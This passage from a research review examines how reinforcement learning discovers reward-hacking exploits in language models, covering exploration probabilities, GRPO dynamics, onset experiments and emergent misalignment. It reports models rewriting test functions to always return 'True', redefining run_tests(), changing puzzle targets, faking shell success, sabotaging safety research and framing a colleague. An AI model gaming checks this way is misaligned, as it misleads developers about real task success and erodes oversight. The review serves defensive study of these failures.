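$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_k r_k \pi_k \left( \mathbf{1}[k=i] - \pi_i \right) = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i J = \pi_i (r_i - J)$$

The term $r_i - J$ is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor $\pi_i$ shrinks the gradient towards zero as the action becomes rare, however large its reward.

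Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5, tampering earns 1, and the policy tampers once in a million attempts. The gradient for the tampering weight is about $10^{-6} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. With a learning rate of 1, the learner needs about 500,000 updates to double the probability of tampering and about a million to make it as common as honest work. These figures assume exact gradients, which average over every action and so require the reward for each one to be known. A learner that samples its actions will usually get a batch of only honest attempts, all with a reward of 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

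An untried action can still gain or lose probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. Untried actions become slightly less likely when a tried action does better than the baseline, and more likely when it does worse. A learner that keeps failing therefore becomes more likely to take actions it hasn't tried, which may include an exploit, even though it has learned nothing about the exploit.

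An agent can also come to favour a mediocre action over a better one that it takes less often. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran exact gradient updates on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The actions' starting probabilities were 1, 5 and 94 per cent respectively. The average reward was 0.149, so the gradient was about 0.009 for the best action and 0.038 for the middling one. The policy shifted towards the middling action and took more than 7,000 updates to shift away from it. When the two better actions swapped starting probabilities, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

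*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes self-trapping, which can occur when a policy nearly always takes the second-best action. The policy's occasional bad actions keep its average reward below the second-best action's reward, so the update keeps raising that action's probability. The best action's probability grows only slowly because the policy rarely takes it, and escape can take exponentially long. Large action sets add to the problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs cases in which gradient ascent stays stuck for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions.

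This trap can be useful to a designer worried about tampering, because an agent that learns a decent honest strategy early may not move to a higher-reward exploit for a long time. Mei and Osband's remedy gives more weight to actions that are both rare and better than average. It helps the agent leave a poor strategy sooner, and would presumably make it move to an exploit sooner too.

### The chance of finding an exploit

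Suppose each rollout has the same small chance $p$ of hitting on the exploit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one discovery in $N$ rollouts is

$$P(\text{discovery}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance per rollout | 100,000 rollouts | 1 million rollouts | 3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 26% |

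As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of discovery takes about $3/p$ rollouts.

Even modest training runs can make over a million attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They ran 140 steps with 1,024 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 1.15 million attempts. If every problem had contained the same exploit, and each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, the chance of finding it at least once during the run would have been 68 per cent.

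The formula also shows that a test can find no reward edits even when a model makes them at a low rate. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues, the comparison model never edited its reward code in 100,000 attempts. A model with a true rate of 3 edits in 100,000 would produce that result about 5 per cent of the time, but would make about 30 edits in a million rollouts.

In practice $p$ doesn't stay constant, since every update changes the policy. It also varies between tasks, so a test on one set of tasks may miss an exploit that is easier to find on another.

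### From one discovery to a habit

A lone success counts for more in a larger GRPO group. With one reward of 1 and the rest 0 among $G$ rollouts, the mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage of the successful rollout is therefore

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a fraction $q$ of a group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. A single success therefore gets about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64, while each failure gets about −0.26 and −0.13, respectively.

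Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, it reinforces an exploit most when honest attempts fail. The exploit's advantage is only 0.88 if it passes alongside eight honest solutions in a group of 16, and zero if every rollout passes. The agent is therefore most likely to learn a rare exploit on tasks that are too hard for it.

One large advantage doesn't make the exploit common straight away, because GRPO normally keeps PPO's clip. If the exploit depends on a single choice and the clip is 20 per cent, its chance might rise from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, and the agent would then need some 800,000 further attempts, on average, to find it again. If each discovery multiplies the chance by $m$, the expected number of rollouts before the exploit takes off is roughly

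$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{pm} + \frac{1}{pm^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{p} \cdot \frac{m}{m-1}$$

For a one-in-a-million exploit, this is 6 million rollouts with $m = 1.2$, but only 1.1 million with $m = 10$. The sum ignores any drop in the exploit's probability between discoveries. Language models can reach the larger multipliers because the clip applies to each token separately. If ten tokens each become 20 per cent more likely, the whole sequence becomes about six times more likely. An update may also make similar exploits more likely, including ones the model has never produced.

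Mroueh proves that, under idealised conditions, repeated GRPO updates make a model's success rate settle above its starting value, provided that value is above zero. "Success" means whatever the grader accepts, so the result covers exploits as well as honest solutions.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how few successes can be enough for learning to begin. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them for correctly carrying out two to four operations in a row, with both kinds mixed. Before this stage, all three could do the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. After 150 updates, two models still solved none. The third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 48 per cent of its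 attempts. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each before the updates began.

Finding a reward doesn't guarantee learning from it, though. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some training examples even when some rollouts earn positive reward.

### Exploits that take many unusual steps

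Suppose a Q-learning agent has four actions and explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An exploit requires six particular actions in a row, none of which the agent currently rates best. At each step, the agent picks the required action with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$, so the chance of the whole sequence is

$$\left( \frac{0.1}{4} \right)^6 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

The agent has about a 2.4 in ten billion chance of finding the exploit on each try, so it would need about 12 billion tries to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

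The protection depends much more on the number of unusual choices than on the length of the sequence. If five of the six actions are ones the agent already rates best, it takes each of those with probability 0.925 and the sixth with probability 0.025. The whole sequence then has probability $0.925^5 \times 0.025$, or about 1.7 per cent. An agent pressing buttons in Super Mario World would have to make a long series of strange choices to corrupt the console's memory. A coding agent opens, edits and saves files all the time, so its only unusual choice may be which file to edit.

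Intermediate rewards also remove the protection that limited exploration provides. *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (2023) describes test environments in which the reward lies at the end of a chain of decisions, and suggests making them easier by adding a small reward for each step. The series of gameable tasks that Denison and colleagues used had a similar effect, since their model didn't have to go directly from honest work to editing its reward code.

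### What the convergence theorems assume

The standard theorem for tabular Q-learning implies that the agent eventually learns the value of every action, including tampering. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires the learning rates for each state-action pair to sum to infinity, which lets the estimates recover from any starting error, and the squares of those rates to have a finite sum, which lets random noise average out.

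An $\epsilon$-greedy agent meets the visiting condition only if it can keep returning to every state. A robot that drives off a roof can't return to try again. An agent that tampers with its own training could also break the conditions, for instance by setting its learning rate to zero.

Policy-gradient theorems need a similar condition. Mei and colleagues prove that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy if training has some chance of starting in every state, an assumption they call "sufficient exploration". They illustrate what can go wrong without it using a set of bandit problems with no way to move between them. If training never starts in one of the problems, the gradient there is zero, so the policy there never changes.

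Their bounds also show how slow convergence can be. In the bandit case, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy assigns to the best action during training. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with $c = 10^{-6}$ the bound is uninformative until $t$ passes a trillion. Learning could be faster than that, but the theorem gives little reason to expect a real training run to find the exploit. Anyone who argues from convergence that a reinforcement learning agent must end up wireheading has to explain why its training would get close to the limit.

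### What widens exploration

Developers often widen exploration because too little also keeps agents from learning the intended task. Most methods for doing this don't distinguish good solutions from exploits.

One way to keep a policy exploring is an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its probability more evenly. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy in a bandit takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$. If honest work earns a reward of 1 and an odd action earns 0, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the policy keeps trying the odd action about once in 22,000 attempts instead of gradually abandoning it. That helps if the odd action is a first step towards something rewarding. Mei and colleagues caution that the bonus ignores what the agent hasn't yet learned, so it doesn't really solve the exploration problem.

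Sampling temperature has a larger effect on rare choices. Sampling a language model at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$. Odds of one in a million become one in a thousand at $T = 2$, and one in ten billion at $T = 0.6$. Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens, which reduces their probability to zero. Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely.

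Novelty rewards push the agent towards unfamiliar states, for example with a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state it has visited $n$ times. A state in which the reward process has been tampered with is likely to be unfamiliar. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) lists other methods for language models, such as objectives that count a group of rollouts as successful if any one of them succeeds, and separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability. It notes that such methods give developers little control over what the model explores. Giving the model worked solutions offers more control, but they are expensive to produce.

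Curricula avoid the discovery problem by rewarding something the agent can already do. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that a model could not have seen solutions in training. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, training stalled because every rollout in every group received zero reward.

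They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, as a warm-up. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 0.01 per cent of attempts. But when they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. At 768 rollouts per step, those 450 steps took about 350,000 attempts. A developer who had stopped halfway through them would have seen little sign of the coming jump, and there might be just as little sign that a model is about to learn an exploit.

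Planning can make physical trial and error unnecessary. In the six-step example, four actions give only $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences, so an agent with an accurate model could simulate them all and find the exploit before taking a step towards it. But it is difficult to make the model accurate about tampering. If it has learned only from ordinary behaviour, it has no direct data on what happens to the reward after tampering, though it might generalise or have other sources of information.

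A language model can get the idea of forcing a failing test to pass from programmers' discussions it has read, so it doesn't need to find the idea by trying random tokens. The lowest rate at which Du and colleagues saw their agents edit test files was 2.4 per cent of rollouts. Even at that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has about a one-in-three chance of containing such an edit, so limited exploration is hardly a barrier.

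Qu's experiment shows that as few as 100 written examples can create such an opening. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that stayed at zero, had never seen an example that mixed the two operations. After supervised training on 100 such examples, it succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent. With 300 examples, it succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts after supervised training and 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. Text that explains how to tamper with a grader could plausibly create the same opening for tampering, and such text may already be in the pretraining data.

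### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers studying mathematical reasoning debate whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at producing answers that the base model, the model before this training, could already sample. If it does only the latter, this exploration bound should hold, and the model should not learn an exploit that the base model never produces.

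*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started much of the argument. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with success rate $p$, this is the discovery formula, $1 - (1-p)^k$. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what a model could solve.

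Pass@k can reward lucky guesses, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this explains the result. Under a metric that required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, reinforcement learning helped at every $k$. Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The base models also caught up on coding tasks, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

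Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question. They point out that a standard softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so no answer is impossible in principle, but a model will rarely produce one whose probability is far below one over the number of attempts. One model after prolonged reinforcement learning solved 48 questions that its base model had missed, often in thousands of attempts, but it lost 175 that the base model had solved. An earlier version was much more reliable than the base model on hard graph-colouring puzzles, succeeding on 96 per cent of single attempts against 12 per cent, although both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

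Chen and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large $k$ but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in 8 rollouts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise that estimate much, but it can narrow the model's range of answers and so make it worse at other problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

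They also tried updating the model only on problems it had failed in all 8 rollouts, with a reward of −1 for each failure. This raised pass@256 above the base model on two hard benchmarks. The updates could only push the model away from wrong answers, yet correct ones became easier to find. The drift towards untried actions seen in the bandit can therefore matter in practice. Plain GRPO wouldn't produce this drift here, because it gets no learning signal from groups of rollouts that all fail.

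The Manufactoria result is the clearest case of a model going from no observed successes to near-perfect performance. Partial credit gave the model a reward it could find, so the result challenges the exploration bound less than it seems to. It does show that a model can fail a task 128 times and still learn it through training.

Evidence on combining skills is mixed as well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers in an arithmetic expression. The models generalised to longer problems and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations only if supervised training had already included some chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems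 that required a new strategy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved but suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what the base model can already do. This fits Qu's results, in which a handful of successes separated the model that learned from those that didn't.

For tampering, the thresholds used in this debate may matter more than its outcome. A behaviour with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 has a pass@256 of about 0.3 per cent, so in most tests it would appear to be beyond the base model's abilities. But a run of a million rollouts would sample it about ten times. There also tend to be more chances to find an exploit than to find the solution to a hard problem. The answer to an olympiad question usually helps only with that question, while a trick for making tests pass may work on every coding task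 in the training mix, so every rollout on those tasks is another chance to find it.

The losses that Wu and colleagues measured suggest an opposing effect. If training makes a model favor solutions it already finds often over rare correct ones, it should also make rare exploits harder to find. An agent that gets good at doing the task as intended before it discovers an exploit may therefore become less likely to discover it.

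## Experiments on how training discovers unintended sources of reward

Researchers test this account of exploration by planting exploits in training environments and recording what happens in each rollout. They can then repeat the run with a different model, different data or a different order of problems, and compare how soon hacking becomes common. Most of these experiments use small models, which researchers can afford to train many times, and exploits that a program can recognise. Developers can therefore learn less from the results about large models, or about exploits that nobody thought to look for.

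### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives `solution.py`, which contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py`, which contains the function that checks the answer. It has to return both files in full, so it can change anything in either.

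Each attempt gets two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned files pass their own test. The true reward is 1 if the answer reaches the original target using each of the original numbers once. Training uses the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and the model never receives the true one. An attempt is a hack if

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

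The true reward is exact and takes almost no compute to calculate, which is rare. In most coding environments, someone has to judge whether a program that passes its tests does what it was meant to do.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and only two learned to hack with reinforcement learning alone. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, usually changed the puzzle. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it tried a few sums, reached 175, and changed the target to 175. This is input tampering, because the test takes the target as an input. The other six models got better at the puzzles instead. They could have earned full reward by changing a file they had to copy out anyway, so write access was not enough to make them hack.

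### A few bad examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of these, or about 1.2 per cent, passed because o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't solve the puzzle.

The researchers fine-tuned the six models that hadn't hacked, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models' hacking rates were still near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but most started hacking within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96 per cent. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

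A control run shows that the bad examples caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. With the bad examples included, nearly all of this model's hacks changed the reward function itself by rewriting the checking function to always return "True".

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of exactly 2,000 examples, to separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of the amount of data.

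| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% bad examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking started latest when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad. The share of bad examples may matter more than their number, because Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after 100 bad examples in 2,000 than after about 190 in 15,599. Fine-tuning on data that was 95 per cent honest also seems to have protected Qwen2.5-3B, which had reached a hacking rate of about 60 per cent with no fine-tuning. A model that can solve more puzzles has fewer groups of rollouts in which an exploit is the only success.

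The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, Khalifa and colleagues counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after it. The models mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into their programs, a method they had not practised on Countdown. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so these figures are less certain than those for the puzzles.

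An exploit is easy to discover in Countdown-Code. The model handles the test file in every attempt, the prompt specifies that only passing the test earns reward, and a single edit is enough. The model would presumably need more examples to start using an exploit that took many turns and several unusual choices.

### From a rare attempt to a habit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, measured how often a model tried an exploit before any training. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems from the website LeetCode and mentioned in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the model's answer defined a function with that name, the new function replaced the real one. The prompt didn't mention this loophole, which a programmer could plausibly leave by mistake.

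The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one hack or attempted hack every four or five steps, or about 20 in the first 80 to 100 steps if the rate had stayed the same. By then, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. The trained models hacked about 79 per cent of the time on test problems, even though the evaluation function had various other names there.

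In another version, a perfect detector removed every successful hack before it could influence an update. Hacking still rose slowly, to 0.9 per cent. The detector had let through answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function, and these became more common. Training can therefore make an exploit more likely by reinforcing similar behaviour, even when the learner never trains on a rollout where the exploit earned undeserved reward.

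The exploits that start this process may not look like cheating. For *reward hacking indicators*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some exploits and watched for different ones. At the first checkpoint, it found two of these in about 10,000 attempts. More complicated exploits generally appeared later. Among 56 exploits at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5 per cent came with reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". In these cases, the model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that fooled the checker. At a much later checkpoint, 17 per cent of exploits came with reasoning that contained no such word.

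This makes very rare exploits hard to measure in advance. EleutherAI tried to estimate their probability by starting the model off with reasoning about exploits and correcting for how unlikely the model was to produce that reasoning on its own. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. A developer relying on the estimate would have expected almost no exploits in a million rollouts, instead of about 300. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that exploits develop in the same order under reinforcement learning.

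### How far the starting rate predicts the onset of hacking

Researchers disagree about how much the starting rate reveals. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found it informative, while Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that it doesn't determine when hacking takes over. A simple model of growth helps explain how both can be right. Suppose each training step adds a constant amount $g$ to the log-odds of the exploit, and let $p_0$ be its probability at the start. The exploit then reaches half of all rollouts at step

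$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{g} \ln \frac{1 - p_0}{p_0}$$

The onset of an exploit depends on both its starting rate and how fast it grows. An exploit that starts at 1 per cent and grows at $g = 0.05$ reaches half of rollouts after about 92 steps. One that starts at 0.1 per cent but grows at $g = 0.1$ gets there sooner, after about 69 steps.

Prime Intellect, a company with a platform for training models, varied the starting rate and kept most other things the same. It had Llama-3.2-1B write stories about an ancient forest and gave extra reward for a word it never revealed to the model. The last column below gives the formula's result with $g = 0.23$, a value that fits the two most common words shown.

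| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Steps by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 28 |

The formula fails for the rare words because it assumes steady growth from the first step. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would at first appear in only about one step in five, and the other steps would not reinforce it. The extra time went to searching for the exploit, which took up most of the run for the rarest word. The starting rates are also rough, since those for the three rarest words match what one, two and three appearances in 640 stories would give.

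Prime Intellect concludes that rarity makes an exploit slow to take hold but never makes it safe. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the rarest word appeared about once in 600 stories. If a word appeared once in a million stories, the same run of 100 steps would have had about a 1 per cent chance of producing it even once.

In a further experiment, the company kept "silver" as the rewarded word and changed the difficulty of the official task, which was to write a short text that satisfied several rules. The word took over after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took over after 58 steps when the model earned partial credit for each rule, and after 77 steps in an easier version with partial credit. The word's starting rate can't explain much of the difference, because the prompts were identical.

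A rule can also backfire. When the company banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the model hacked more readily, apparently because the ban made it harder to improve at the official task.

Deng and colleagues compared whole training set-ups, so both the starting rate of hacking and the speed of its growth varied. One of their models hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts were hacks. They also found that the most common flaw at the start isn't always the one that grows. In an environment where programs only had to pass the visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first, and programs with the example answers written into them were much rarer. The programs with written-in answers came to dominate because that method works on every problem, while a wrong program that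 passes by luck usually helps with only one.

A measured starting rate therefore helps compare exploits within one training run, but it is a poor guide to whether one run is safer than another.

### Rollouts, difficulty and the order of problems

Deng and colleagues carried out 325 training runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, producing over 19 million rollouts. The runs used 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problems, problem order and training settings. Most runs used the same loophole as Wong and colleagues. "Onset" means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, so hacking can be common well before onset.

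Hacking began at an earlier training step when there were more rollouts per problem. If an exploit has a 0.09 per cent chance of appearing in each rollout, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.4 per cent chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 5.6 per cent chance. GRPO also gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group. But part of the effect comes from measuring the onset in steps. With the same number of problems per step, a run with 64 rollouts per problem makes four times as many attempts in each step as a run with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean that hacking began after fewer attempts.

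Training on easy problems before hard ones, a common choice because it helps models learn, also tended to make reward hacking start sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where correct solutions are rare and compete less with the exploit. This is consistent with GRPO, which reinforces an exploit most when the honest attempts in the same group fail.

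In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking. The two results are compatible because easy problems mixed in throughout training let honest solutions keep earning reward, while easy problems placed at the start are gone by the time the model reaches the hard ones.

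In the Prime Intellect experiments, however, a very easy task also encouraged hacking. When the model could get full marks from the first step, "silver" took over after 47 steps, sooner than the 58 steps it took with the full set of rules and partial credit. The results differ because the reward for "silver" was added to the reward for the task, so two answers that both did the task perfectly could still get different rewards. In the LeetCode environment, a hack and a correct solution get the same reward, so a hack has no advantage in a group where every other attempt is correct.

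To avoid running every recipe in full, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. At each step, it uses these probabilities to draw results for a batch of problems. It then adjusts the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch, because a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The researchers fitted the adjustments to ten runs of the smaller model and used them to predict runs of the larger one.

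Across eight recipes, the simulator's estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5 per cent, which shows how much runs of a single recipe vary. Neither method had any error on one recipe with a low learning rate, presumably because hacking never took over within the run. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 12.9 per cent.

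The researchers then used the simulator to choose four problem orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. The comparison favours the chosen orders a little, because one of the ordinary orders put the most hackable problems first and another put the easiest first.

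A later onset gives developers more time to train before they have to stop, but it doesn't remove the exploit. The method can predict the onset of an exploit only if that exploit occurred in earlier runs and a detector recognised it.

### Telling the model about exploits before training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used some of the company's real coding environments. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report that Anthropic apparently had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover the exploits in these environments unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore gave the models this knowledge in advance, either by describing the exploits in the prompt or by training on artificial documents, such as news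 articles and blog posts, that explained them. The models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

The experiments show that a model can use during training what it has read beforehand. They can't show how long a model would take to discover the exploits alone, because the experimenters supplied knowledge of the exploits.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models. The three exploits were to make an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program before the tests run, and change the test report to "passed". After training on about 70,000 documents, the models mentioned these exploits in 25 to 30 per cent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 per cent before. But without hints in the prompt,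 the trained models used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never did.

This small difference was enough for both versions of Olmo 3 to go on to hack reliably during reinforcement learning, but not for either version of GPT-OSS. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to hack. In the runs that relied on documents alone, Golechha and colleagues also had to widen exploration by using larger groups of rollouts and letting the probability of a successful action rise further in each update. Harder problems also made hacking more consistent.

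In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable could speed up hacking even when the prompt already gave hints. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest work earned little. Models first given the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Because the documents also explained the exploits, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from knowing about an exploit and how much from being more willing to use it.

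### Models that find exploits unaided

Some models find exploits without being told about them. Yudelson and Ivanov gave no such hints when they trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, but they did arrange the environments in a curriculum to encourage exploration. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS found a trick that worked on every task in an environment the researchers thought they had built to prevent this. It replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. This is reward tampering because it corrupts the test results, and the researchers had not planted the exploit.

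The same model had failed to learn hacking from documents in the replication by Golechha and colleagues, so discovery depends on the environment as well as the model. Kimi hacked in other environments but never found the exploit in one made up of software repairs. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect Kimi's lower initial tendency to hack and poorly chosen training settings may both have contributed.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a more general failure to learn exploits. The group wrote roughly 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Yet the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to replace `run_tests()` in every run that Wong and colleagues observed.

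One likely reason is that replacing `run_tests()` worked on every problem, so each discovery made the next one more likely. When there were 26 exploits, each worked on only one kind of checker, so discovering one helped with only a fraction of the problems. The Qwen models also seem to generalise less from one exploit to others. After fine-tuning on half of the exploits, GPT-OSS-20b used unfamiliar ones in about 25 per cent of cases without being asked to, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent. When the prompt asked for exploits, both found about 35 per cent, so they were about equally able to find exploits but differed in how readily they looked for them.

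### Effects beyond the exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues drew most attention for finding that models that had learned reward hacking also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

Jose and Stastny found a similar pattern in their own environment. Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never did. It rose less when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, although those models hacked too. How a model understands the exploit therefore seems to affect what else it learns. However, models given documents with much the same message ended up more misaligned than models that were not.

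Other replications produced weaker effects. Golechha and colleagues saw consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. One Olmo model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65 per cent of trials, but scored 10 per cent or less on the other tests they reported. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond hacking itself. Both of their models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they weren't immune to misalignment. The researchers suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas a model that discovers exploits one at a time may learn them only as separate tricks.

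## Limiting exploration on purpose, and what the limits cost

In most of these experiments, hacking took hold because a model happened to sample an exploit and training then made it more common. Designers can limit exploration deliberately by removing options from the agent, penalising it for straying from familiar behaviour, or having it ask a person before it tries anything new. These limits differ greatly in what they guarantee. Most also restrict good strategies along with exploits, because their rules don't distinguish between the two.

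### Removing actions

The strictest limit removes an option. If the software around a language model refuses to run any command that writes to the test files, the model cannot edit them with such a command, however much reward the edit would earn. Training alone can only make the edit extremely rare, because an ordinary language model still gives it some positive probability, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

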